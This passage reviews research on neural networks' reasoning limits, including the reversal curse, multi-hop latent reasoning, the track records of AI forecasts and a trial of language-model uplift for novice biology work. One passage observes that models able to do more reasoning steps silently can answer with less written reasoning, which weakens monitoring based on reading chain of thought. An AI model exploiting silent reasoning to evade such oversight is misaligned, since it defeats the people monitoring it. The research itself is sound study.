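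These failures only partly resemble the arbitrary gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected in networks, because their argument was about which thoughts a mind can have, not which facts it can recall. A model that fails to reverse a fact can recall it when prompted with one of its two terms but not the other, and may still understand the reversed sentence perfectly well.

### Facts learned in one direction

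In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people. Thirty facts began with the name, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 began with the description, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers then asked the model newly worded questions in both directions.

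| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because an answer had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name. A score of zero could hide partial learning, so the researchers checked the probability the model assigned to the right name when given the description. It was no higher than for a random name from the same set at all four model sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Training on facts about other people in both orders did not help, and neither did a dataset about ten times as large, tried on the smallest model.

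Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect with facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it correctly named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked for a child of each parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son.

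The celebrity test is weaker evidence than the one with invented people. The researchers did not know the order in which GPT-4's training data stated each fact, and they started from pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in one direction. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so avoidance cannot fully explain the gap.

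People show a milder version of the effect. For instance, they find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards. Berglund and colleagues knew of no human case as stark as the one they found in language models, but they did not test people.

### Why one direction does not bring the other

Next-word training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises this probability, where the bar means "given":

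P(Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Tom Cruise's mother is)

The reversed question depends on a different one:

P(Tom Cruise | Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is)

The update changes how the network processes "Tom Cruise", so that his name leads to his mother's. Changing how it processes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would be useful later, but the error signal does not produce that change because her name comes last in the sentence. Berglund and colleagues only sketched this explanation, but later experiments support it.

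If the fact is in the prompt, the model does not have to retrieve it from its weights. Attention can find one name in the text and copy the other, whichever came first. Given the fact and three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it at least 96% of the time. Weaker models can still fail. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), GPT-2 strongly preferred a wrong name when it had to reverse a father-and-son sentence in its prompt, a problem the larger Mistral-7B mostly avoided.

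### Attempts to cure the reversal curse

A fair test has to reverse the relation as well as the names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid reversal of "A is B". A model that concluded from "A dog is an animal" that every animal is a dog would be wrong.

The most direct remedy is to train on both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with the word order reversed, keeping names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They argued that more ordinary text would not be enough, because a few names and facts account for most mentions, and a rare fact may appear in only one order even in trillions of words.

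Other remedies change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) repeated the test on facts learned name first. GLM, a language model with a different training objective, scored about 80%, while Llama scored 0%. A new method of further training raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

Recent work mostly agrees about the cause. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled data to separate the effect of word order from that of the meaning of relations such as "parent of" and "child of". Models learned that the relations were inverses, and training that included both orders made accuracy nearly equal in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several training methods and found that reversal worked only if the model was trained to predict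 the name it would later have to supply. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. A model that answers both questions about Tom Cruise and his mother may therefore have learned two facts, while a person would have learned one.

Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the reversal curse more to representation, arguing that a transformer does not represent a person consistently when the person's name appears in different roles. They built a network that predicts internal representations and report that it is the first to reverse facts without specially augmented data or a change in which words the model can see.

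Berglund and colleagues' claim still holds for the systems it covered. A model that learns a fact in one order through ordinary next-word training does not learn to retrieve it in the other order just from that. The claim would be false if extended to all neural networks, because other training objectives and Wang and Sun's design have succeeded. It also does not apply to facts in the prompt, which models could reverse in Berglund and colleagues' own tests. It is less clear how often the curse still affects the best current models, since the studies from 2025 and 2026 are controlled experiments and do not repeat the celebrity test on those models. Users would not notice the curse wherever the training data contains both orders.

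### The compositionality gap

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues described a failure to combine two known facts, which they called the compositionality gap. They tested models of the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic knowledge, and found that larger models did not have a smaller gap. The gap is a fraction:

compositionality gap = questions with both facts right but the combined answer wrong ÷ questions with both facts right

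*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 questions that each combined two facts. For example, to name the capital of Hamlet's country, a model has to get from Hamlet to Denmark and from Denmark to Copenhagen. Qwen3-1.7B had learned both facts in all 20 cases but answered only 12 of the combined questions correctly, a gap of 40%. With a different wording it answered 14 correctly, and the gap fell to 30%. A typical error was to stop halfway and answer "Denmark".

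Writing out the steps avoids this problem, because once the model has written "Denmark", it only has to answer an ordinary question about the capital of Denmark.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to join facts. For another 243 pairs, it included only the separate facts. On those 243, the models did well when they wrote out the steps but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

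The same models did join facts silently when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They also often succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues warn that tests on invented facts may understate models' ability, while tests on real facts may overstate it because a model may have memorized the answer.

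### Where the second fact is stored

A transformer processes text in a fixed sequence of layers. To answer immediately, it has to identify Hay in an early layer and look up Hay's birthplace in a later one. If the birthplace is stored in a layer before the one that identifies Hay, the network has already passed that layer when it needs to look the birthplace up.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on invented facts. The model learned every individual fact and also trained on combined questions made from some of them. It succeeded on new combinations if the second fact had served as the second step of a combined question in training, and always failed otherwise. The lower layers found the item linking the two facts, but the upper layers had mostly learned to pass finished answers to the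 output rather than look anything up.

Balesni and colleagues forced a model to store the first fact of each pair in its lower layers and the second in higher ones, but it still could not join them. This may be because the higher layers had learned to respond to a name in the text, which may not be the same as responding to the internal result of an earlier lookup.

Zhang and colleagues found that a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once, largely solved the problem. On the second pass, the middle item goes back through the layers that store the facts. Their network then generalized to all the kinds of combinations it had failed on before.

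### From memory and from the prompt

Models join facts much more reliably when the facts are in the prompt than when they must recall them from memory. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off. For questions from memory, they kept only chains in which the model knew each fact on its own. For questions from the prompt, they gave every person and thing in the chain an invented name and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains. The models joined two facts from the prompt every time and three facts at least 94% of the time. From memory, they joined two facts 37 to 64% of the time and four or more at most 12% of the time.

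Models sometimes fail at two-step questions even when the prompt contains all the information they need. Detkov and colleagues also gave the three models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points. The models could nearly always name a point directly connected to the starting point, but named one exactly two connections away only 9 to 40% of the time. This task is harder than following a single chain because the model also has to rule out directly connected points.

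The amount of training a model has had also matters. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said, for example, that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. When asked for Bob's birth year, no model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% on the shortest prompts but lost most of that advantage when the prompt also included 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models had no later training on instructions or reasoning, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger ones may learn the skill. Models therefore have to acquire the ability to join facts in a prompt, even if the best ones now have it for short chains.

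### Does the gap shrink with size?

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on four tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% for the model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. The improvement slowed with size, and the gap did not shrink between the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters.

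Reasoning models had a smaller gap than ordinary models of the same generation. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. The models in each pair differ in more than whether they write out their steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of doing so.

A smaller gap also does not prove that a model is joining facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined a Llama model's internal activity as it answered correctly. When it translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. The model may have learned a direct link from films to years, and larger models have room for more such links.

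Increasing model size did not help when the training data could not have contained the links between facts. The models trained in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) knew nearly all the single facts but scored at chance on held-out combinations of two or three, whatever their size. The paper attributes this gap to what models see in pretraining, not to a lack of capacity. Research summarized in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) suggests that larger models get better at finding the middle item but hardly any better at the second lookup.

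The strongest commercial models have nevertheless improved a lot. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions that combine unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Few websites would contain the combined answer, and guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately, but some prompts ended with filler, a count from 1 to 300, which adds no information but gives the network more positions at which to compute.

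| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96.8% across all the questions when it could reason in writing, so the difficulty came from having to answer immediately rather than from the facts. The Gemini scores are less certain because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning, and Greenblatt had to work around it. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that this greatly inflated the scores.

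Greenblatt also checked a January 2023 forecast by the researcher Leo Gao, who predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps by 2026. One of Gao's two test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered it correctly in all 128 attempts, but it is the easier question because a model can look up both numbers at the same time. The other asked which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, so the model had to finish the sum before the last lookup. Gemini got it right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never answered it correctly. Greenblatt judged that Gao had been wrong on both questions, though the evidence on the second is narrower because it depends on one model using filler.

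By September 2026 the limit had risen again. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Subramani (2026) gave two OpenAI models 24 questions, most of them newly invented, and confirmed that neither model used reasoning tokens. One chain ran from a city to its airport, the inventor the airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname and the element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30% of the time. When the question identified the city only as the last capital down the Danube, they scored 70% and 0%. Subramani put Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, but the differences are too large to be chance. The result also matters to people who monitor models by reading their written reasoning, because a model that can do more steps silently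 can answer with less of it.

Whether scale produced this jump is uncertain. Subramani suspects looping, which press reports said Astra uses. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka noted that looping simply adds computation before each word, as a larger model would. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that looping may do more when a network joins facts from memory, because a second pass gives the network another chance to use facts stored in its early layers.

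The finding that the gap does not shrink with size held only for the systems tested. The gap shrank in both families that Khandelwal and Pavlick measured, where size was the main difference between models. The narrower claim that scale alone will not close the gap still stands for facts stored in the weights, since the gains levelled off in the Llama family and nobody has separated the effect of scale from those of architecture and training in Gemini or Astra. Strong models now answer most two-fact questions correctly when the facts are in the prompt or when the models can write out the steps.

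## Which predictions failed, which held, and why

Sceptics have mostly been right about the networks they tested and wrong when they extended their results to networks in general. The table scores fourteen sceptical claims and three optimistic ones. It gives the number of years from each claim until a later system passed the test or, for an optimistic claim, until the evidence went against it. "Training method" marks claims that follow from how a network learns.

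| Claim | Kind | Conditions | Verdict | Years | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks will show arbitrary gaps (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) | Architecture | No built-in symbol system | Refuted | 5 in a toy language, over 30 in English | Several at once |
| Being a network does not explain why minds are systematic (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) | Explanation | None | Still standing | – | – |
| Networks with no variable for verb stems cannot learn the regular past tense (Pinker and Prince, 1988) | Architecture | Learning from examples | Refuted | 30 | Architecture and data |
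| Networks cannot extend a rule outside their training space (Marcus, 1998) | Training method | Separate units for separate features | Still standing | – | – |
| Networks fail on SCAN commands with a new verb (Lake and Baroni, 2017) | Present systems | Trained from scratch | True only of the systems tested | 5 | More varied data |
| Networks fail on longer SCAN commands (Lake and Baroni, 2017) | Present systems | Trained from scratch | True only of the systems tested | 5 | Written steps |
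| Higher COGS scores need a stronger built-in bias (Kim and Linzen, 2020) | Architecture | Trained from scratch | Refuted for the overall score | 1 | Longer training, other settings |
| New structures require a compositional parser (2022) | Architecture | COGS | Refuted for one structure | 4 | More varied data |
| Image generators will not manage five complex scenes (Vitor, 2022) | Forecast | Ten images each, by June 2025 | Refuted | 3 | Several at once |
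| Larger models are no better at joining two known facts (Press, 2022) | Present systems | No written steps | True only of the systems tested | 3 | Scale |
| Models will still struggle to join facts by 2026 (Gao, 2023) | Forecast | No written steps | Refuted | 3 | Unknown |
| Transformers fail at long multiplication (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) | Architecture | No tools | True only of the systems tested | 3 | Reinforcement learning and written steps |
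| Models cannot reverse a fact learned in one order (Berglund and colleagues, 2023) | Training method | Ordinary next-word training | Still standing | – | – |
| Reasoning models fail on large puzzles (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) | Present systems | One attempt, no tools | Still standing | – | – |
| A network has learned the essentials of the past tense (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) | Optimistic | 1986 network | Failed | 2 | – |
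| A bigger but otherwise similar DALL-E will follow complex descriptions (Alexander, 2022) | Optimistic | Within a year or two | Failed | 2 | – |
| Meta-learning meets the 1988 challenge (Lake and Baroni, 2023) | Optimistic | Human-level systematicity | Failed | 3 | – |

### How often scale was enough

Ten of the fourteen sceptical claims no longer hold for later systems, but scale alone was clearly the reason in only one case. In the Llama 3 family, larger models were better at joining two facts, but the gap stopped shrinking before the largest model.

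Two claims stopped holding when models were trained on more varied data, and another two when models wrote out intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning also helped with multiplication. Most of the early gain on COGS came from longer training, which counts partly as scale because it uses more computation, though any university could afford it. In the other four cases, either several things changed at once or nobody outside the company that built the model knows what changed.

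This count probably understates the importance of scale, because few researchers can test it. A university researcher can cheaply change a prompt or a small network's training data, but only a few companies can train a frontier model at several sizes. Scale may have contributed to all four unresolved cases. It probably also helped written steps work, since the model that solved SCAN's length test was large and pretrained.

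Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, describe the same difficulty with well-known language models. Google's 2022 model PaLM had about 1,500 times as many parameters as its 2018 model BERT, but also more than 200 times as much training text, so comparing the two doesn't show which increase mattered more. Rogers and Luccioni accept that larger models tend to do better when the architecture and data stay the same, but stress that more text also brings more knowledge.

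In 2022, even Alexander saw only a 40% chance that scaling would lead to human-level AI without another major change of method, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### Architectures, present systems and explanations

All five claims about an architecture have met at least a partial counterexample. Each explained a real failure by a trait that many untested networks shared, such as the lack of variables or built-in grammar.

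Critics of symbolic AI overreached in the same way. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their original sources, judged that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was largely right in 1965 about the AI of his day, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods then in use. Taken literally, these statements also apply to today's neural networks, which run on digital computers.

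The two claims about training methods have held because they follow from how the weights change in a network of any size. But such claims are of little use for predicting what the next system can do, because engineers can change the conditions the claims depend on, for example by splitting words into familiar pieces or training on facts in both orders.

Researchers' claims about existing systems were accurate at the time, but most did not stay accurate for long. The claims made since 2017 that later systems overtook had lasted a median of three years. This median excludes claims that still hold, which could last much longer, so it is not an estimate of how long a new claim will last.

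The explanatory claim is different because no test score can refute it. The objection is that networks learn too much, which a higher score would not answer. Pinker and Prince objected in 1988 that the past-tense network could easily learn to say words backwards. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models. It argues that they often learn artificial languages unlike any human one, such as partly reversed languages, as easily as real ones, and so lack the innate biases that help children. Other researchers dispute this finding.

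### How old failures become general limits

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) calls it underclaiming when researchers imply that the best systems can do less than they can. One of its examples begins with a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who automatically inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a reading-comprehension test. The added sentences misled many leading models but not people. On one of the two altered tests, the best model's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that test, roughly halving the error rate. Yet in 2020 Linzen, who also helped design COGS, cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

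Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models, all from one 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Such a delay can hide large improvements. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. A reader who surveyed the literature would therefore have compared the successes of new models with the weaknesses of old ones.

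The same thing happens over much longer periods. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that simple statistical models of word sequences could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) compares citing that failure as evidence against modern language models to citing the Wright brothers' first flights as evidence about jets.

Such errors persist partly because developers check that each new model can still do what the last one could, but few people rerun the tests that earlier models failed. For example, the controlled studies of 2025 and 2026 did not repeat the celebrity test for reversed facts on the best current models.

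Some tests also contain only questions that a particular model got wrong. Bowman notes that anyone can build a test on which a model scores zero if the model makes any mistakes, and that the same is true of a careful person whose judgements sometimes differ from the majority's. He therefore asks researchers who report a failure to state which model failed, whether much better models exist, and whether the test was meant to trick the model.

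### Ability and test performance

A score depends on how the tester poses the task as well as on what the system can do. The GPT-3 model that solved SCAN's length test did badly on it until worked examples showed it how to break down each command. Its weights hadn't changed, so the lower score understated its ability.

A system can do a task if at least one reasonable way of asking produces the right answer, and it cannot if none does. One sound success therefore shows that the system can do the task, while a failure rules out only one way of asking. The fine-tuned GPT-3's correct products that followed faulty written steps do not count as sound successes.

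Successes are weaker evidence when the claim is about reliability. Alexander could win his bet with one good image in ten per prompt, but someone who needs every image to be right would learn more from the nine bad ones. Many exchanges between sceptics and optimists go wrong because one side is talking about what a system can do at its best and the other about what it does every time.

Failures are also weak evidence that a system lacks an ability entirely. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave a five-year-old the questions Marcus had used on GPT-3. She got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. One child is a very small sample, but nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she had no understanding of the world. Marcus thinks the comparison misses the point because more data about how people use words can raise scores without any comprehension. He may be right, but then his claim is about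 what explains the scores, and the errors cannot settle that.

### What sceptics say about the successes

Contamination is a serious problem for language-model tests in general. Rogers and Luccioni cite an index of known cases, with 375 entries by 2024, and a study in which OpenAI's models did better on old tests than on new ones. Until spring 2023, OpenAI could by default train on what users sent through its API. Researchers who tried their hardest questions on GPT-3 may therefore have added those questions to the training data for its successors.

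Contamination can explain few of the reversals in the table. In four of the ten cases, the researchers trained small networks from scratch and controlled the training data. There are also far too many pairs of ten-digit numbers for a model to have memorized their products. Contamination is most plausible in the image bet, though models have since succeeded on many other prompts.

Sceptics also argue that developers repair failures one at a time. Rogers and Luccioni write that when a model does badly in some area, a common response is to collect or create data for it, which amounts to adding knowledge by hand. That fairly describes training on extra SCAN verbs or on reversed text. Researchers can measure how far a repair reaches. Training transformers on more varied noun phrases helped them a great deal with subjects like "the pizza in the oven", but hardly at all with subjects that contain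 relative clauses. Some repairs are therefore narrow and others are not, and researchers cannot tell whether a repair is narrow from a higher score on the original test.

Sceptics also reply that the successes belong to a method they had recommended. Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026) discussed leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. At its centre he found a 3,167-line file of conventional code, much of it IF-THEN rules with 486 branch points. He called this a vindication of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs and which he says he has advocated for 25 years. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, also rejects the view that scaling is all AI needs. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for arguing that general methods with more computation win in the long run, disagrees. He said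 in an article carried by Scientific American that adding hand-made symbolic parts is "probably a mistake".

Marcus is right that when a system succeeds by running code, its success is not evidence for scale alone. The million-move Tower of Hanoi solution supports him, since it relied on a program to split up the task. But the length of a code file does not show how much the code contributes. Measuring that would require running the same program with a weaker model and the same model with a simpler program. Symbolic code had a known role in only one of the ten reversals, the SCAN length test, where it expanded the model's shorthand.

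His definition is also so broad that almost any success could count as neurosymbolic, since almost every AI product surrounds a network with ordinary software. This is the "mere implementation" objection in a new form. To fix the problem, sceptics would again have to specify in advance which part of a system must be symbolic and what would count as a purely neural success.

### Optimists' missed deadlines

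Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Simon gave the lecture on November 14, 1957, so the deadline was 1967. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after that deadline (Conversable Economist, 2020, which reprints the predictions).

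In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. But if late successes count, an optimist who predicts something possible can never be wrong. The chess prediction failed because it came true late, even though Simon was right about what computers could do.

The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to take over the hardest problems in science would arrive in 1978. Muehlhauser reports that by 1970 Good had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. No such machine had arrived by either date.

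Recent deadlines have been much shorter. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025 (quoted in Marcus, 2025, *Review of past predictions*). On an ordinary reading he was wrong, because the best models by then beat most people at many tasks but still failed at others that people find easy.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted on March 10, 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). As worded, the prediction is too vague to test because he did not specify whose code. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny of Anthropic was managing a few hundred AI agents in a morning, and sometimes tens of thousands in a day. That fits the prediction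 for one engineer at a leading company, but the report came after both deadlines and gives no percentage for programmers in general.

In a later interview with Patel, Amodei said that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". A year or two is a small error in a forecast about a decade, but it is longer than either of his deadlines for code.

Later accounts have exaggerated the optimists' errors, much as they have exaggerated networks' failures. A 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found other clear errors in the article. He also found that Simon's often-quoted claim that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do came from a passage about which jobs people would keep.

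### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

Ten of the fourteen cases are reversals, but that proportion does not show how often sceptical claims fail in general. Bold claims about what networks cannot do tend to become famous and are easier to overturn, while modest claims that remain true attract few follow-up studies. The cases also overlap, because Marcus, Lake and Baroni account for several of them and the same advances in language models helped overturn more than one.

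Famous optimists such as Simon and Minsky are just as unrepresentative, and a history based on quotations from them would miss their colleagues' caution. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, only 27% expected adult human-level machine intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

Complete lists of predictions avoid some of this bias. The State of AI Report, an annual review that publicly grades its own forecasts, made 69 from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Probably few of these forecasts concern systematicity, but the number of misses makes the record more believable.

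Self-grading is a weakness even when the list of predictions is complete. Marcus counts himself right on 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025. Some were fairly safe, such as his prediction that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year. Supporters of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say 86% of his predictions were accurate, but Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), puts the figure for the same predictions at 7%. Luu also checked predictions by Zitron, a prominent AI sceptic, and found nearly all of them wrong.

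Outside grading can also be flawed. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) extracted 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's posts and used language models to score them. No person checked the verdicts, and the project's author called this criticism fair in a discussion reproduced on frontpage. The total also depends on what counts as one claim. A remark about a bug in one product counts as much as a prediction about the limits of scaling, so a critic could score well by being right about most of the details while being wrong about where the technology is going.

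## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities and what happened

Forecasting studies avoid some of the bias in a collection of famous predictions, because the organizers choose the questions in advance and score every answer. In recent years, researchers have asked experts and experienced forecasters when AI would reach particular levels in mathematics and biology. They mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests that a model takes by itself, but overestimated how much it would help beginners in a large laboratory trial.

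### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and others were experts on one of these subjects. The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers.

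The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results that AI later achieved. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
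| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so one surprise would not show that the forecasters had judged badly. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor judgment, but weaker than four independent mistakes would be, because all four resulted from the same advances in language models.

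The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

Across the 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individually, they were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend rule. Many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours such rules, so the result doesn't show that extending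 a trend is the best way to forecast AI.

The organizers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust. They compared each person's accuracy up to 2025 with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. So far, a good record on short-run questions gives little reason to believe someone's view of the long run, whether alarmed or calm.

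### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve problems that arise in virology experiments. The median respondent expected a language model to match the best of five teams of virologists after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025. OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, only months after the survey, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

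The mistake mattered because the experts' estimates of danger depended on this test. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match the top virologists on it.

In the summer of 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site came closer to measuring the danger itself with a trial of uplift, meaning how much more people can do with an AI model's help than without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe randomly dividing 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading language models with some safety filters off. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without a teacher on three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing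 a virus.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The last column of the table shows the second percentage divided by the first.

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
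| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecast of 27% was clearly too high, since it implied about 21 successes among the 77 people with language models and there were four. The virologists' percentage forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they expected the smallest uplift, so they were closest to the actual ratio.

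The trial is much weaker evidence about that ratio. Only nine people across the two groups completed all three tasks, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes even the overall forecast of 2.3. Hong and colleagues calculate that if language models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Partial progress suggests that the models helped somewhat. People with language models succeeded at keeping cells alive more often than the others (68.8% versus 55.3%) and about six days sooner, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it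 deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, the data fit a modest benefit better than no benefit, and they are hard to reconcile with a fivefold one.

### Why a test score and uplift can diverge

The novices in the trial had access to o3, the same model that had matched the top virologists, yet hardly any of them finished. The contrast between the two results therefore cannot be due to the trial using weaker models.

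One difference is that experts wrote the virology test in technical language and included the relevant details, while a beginner whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, describe it and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suspect that novices often could not recognize a wrong or incomplete reply. In the DNA task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. People with language models placed their first orders sooner than those without but were no more likely to order the right materials.

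Some skills, such as manual technique, are also easier to learn from a video than from written advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The people who used the models most were no better at keeping cells alive than those who used them least, so more use of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

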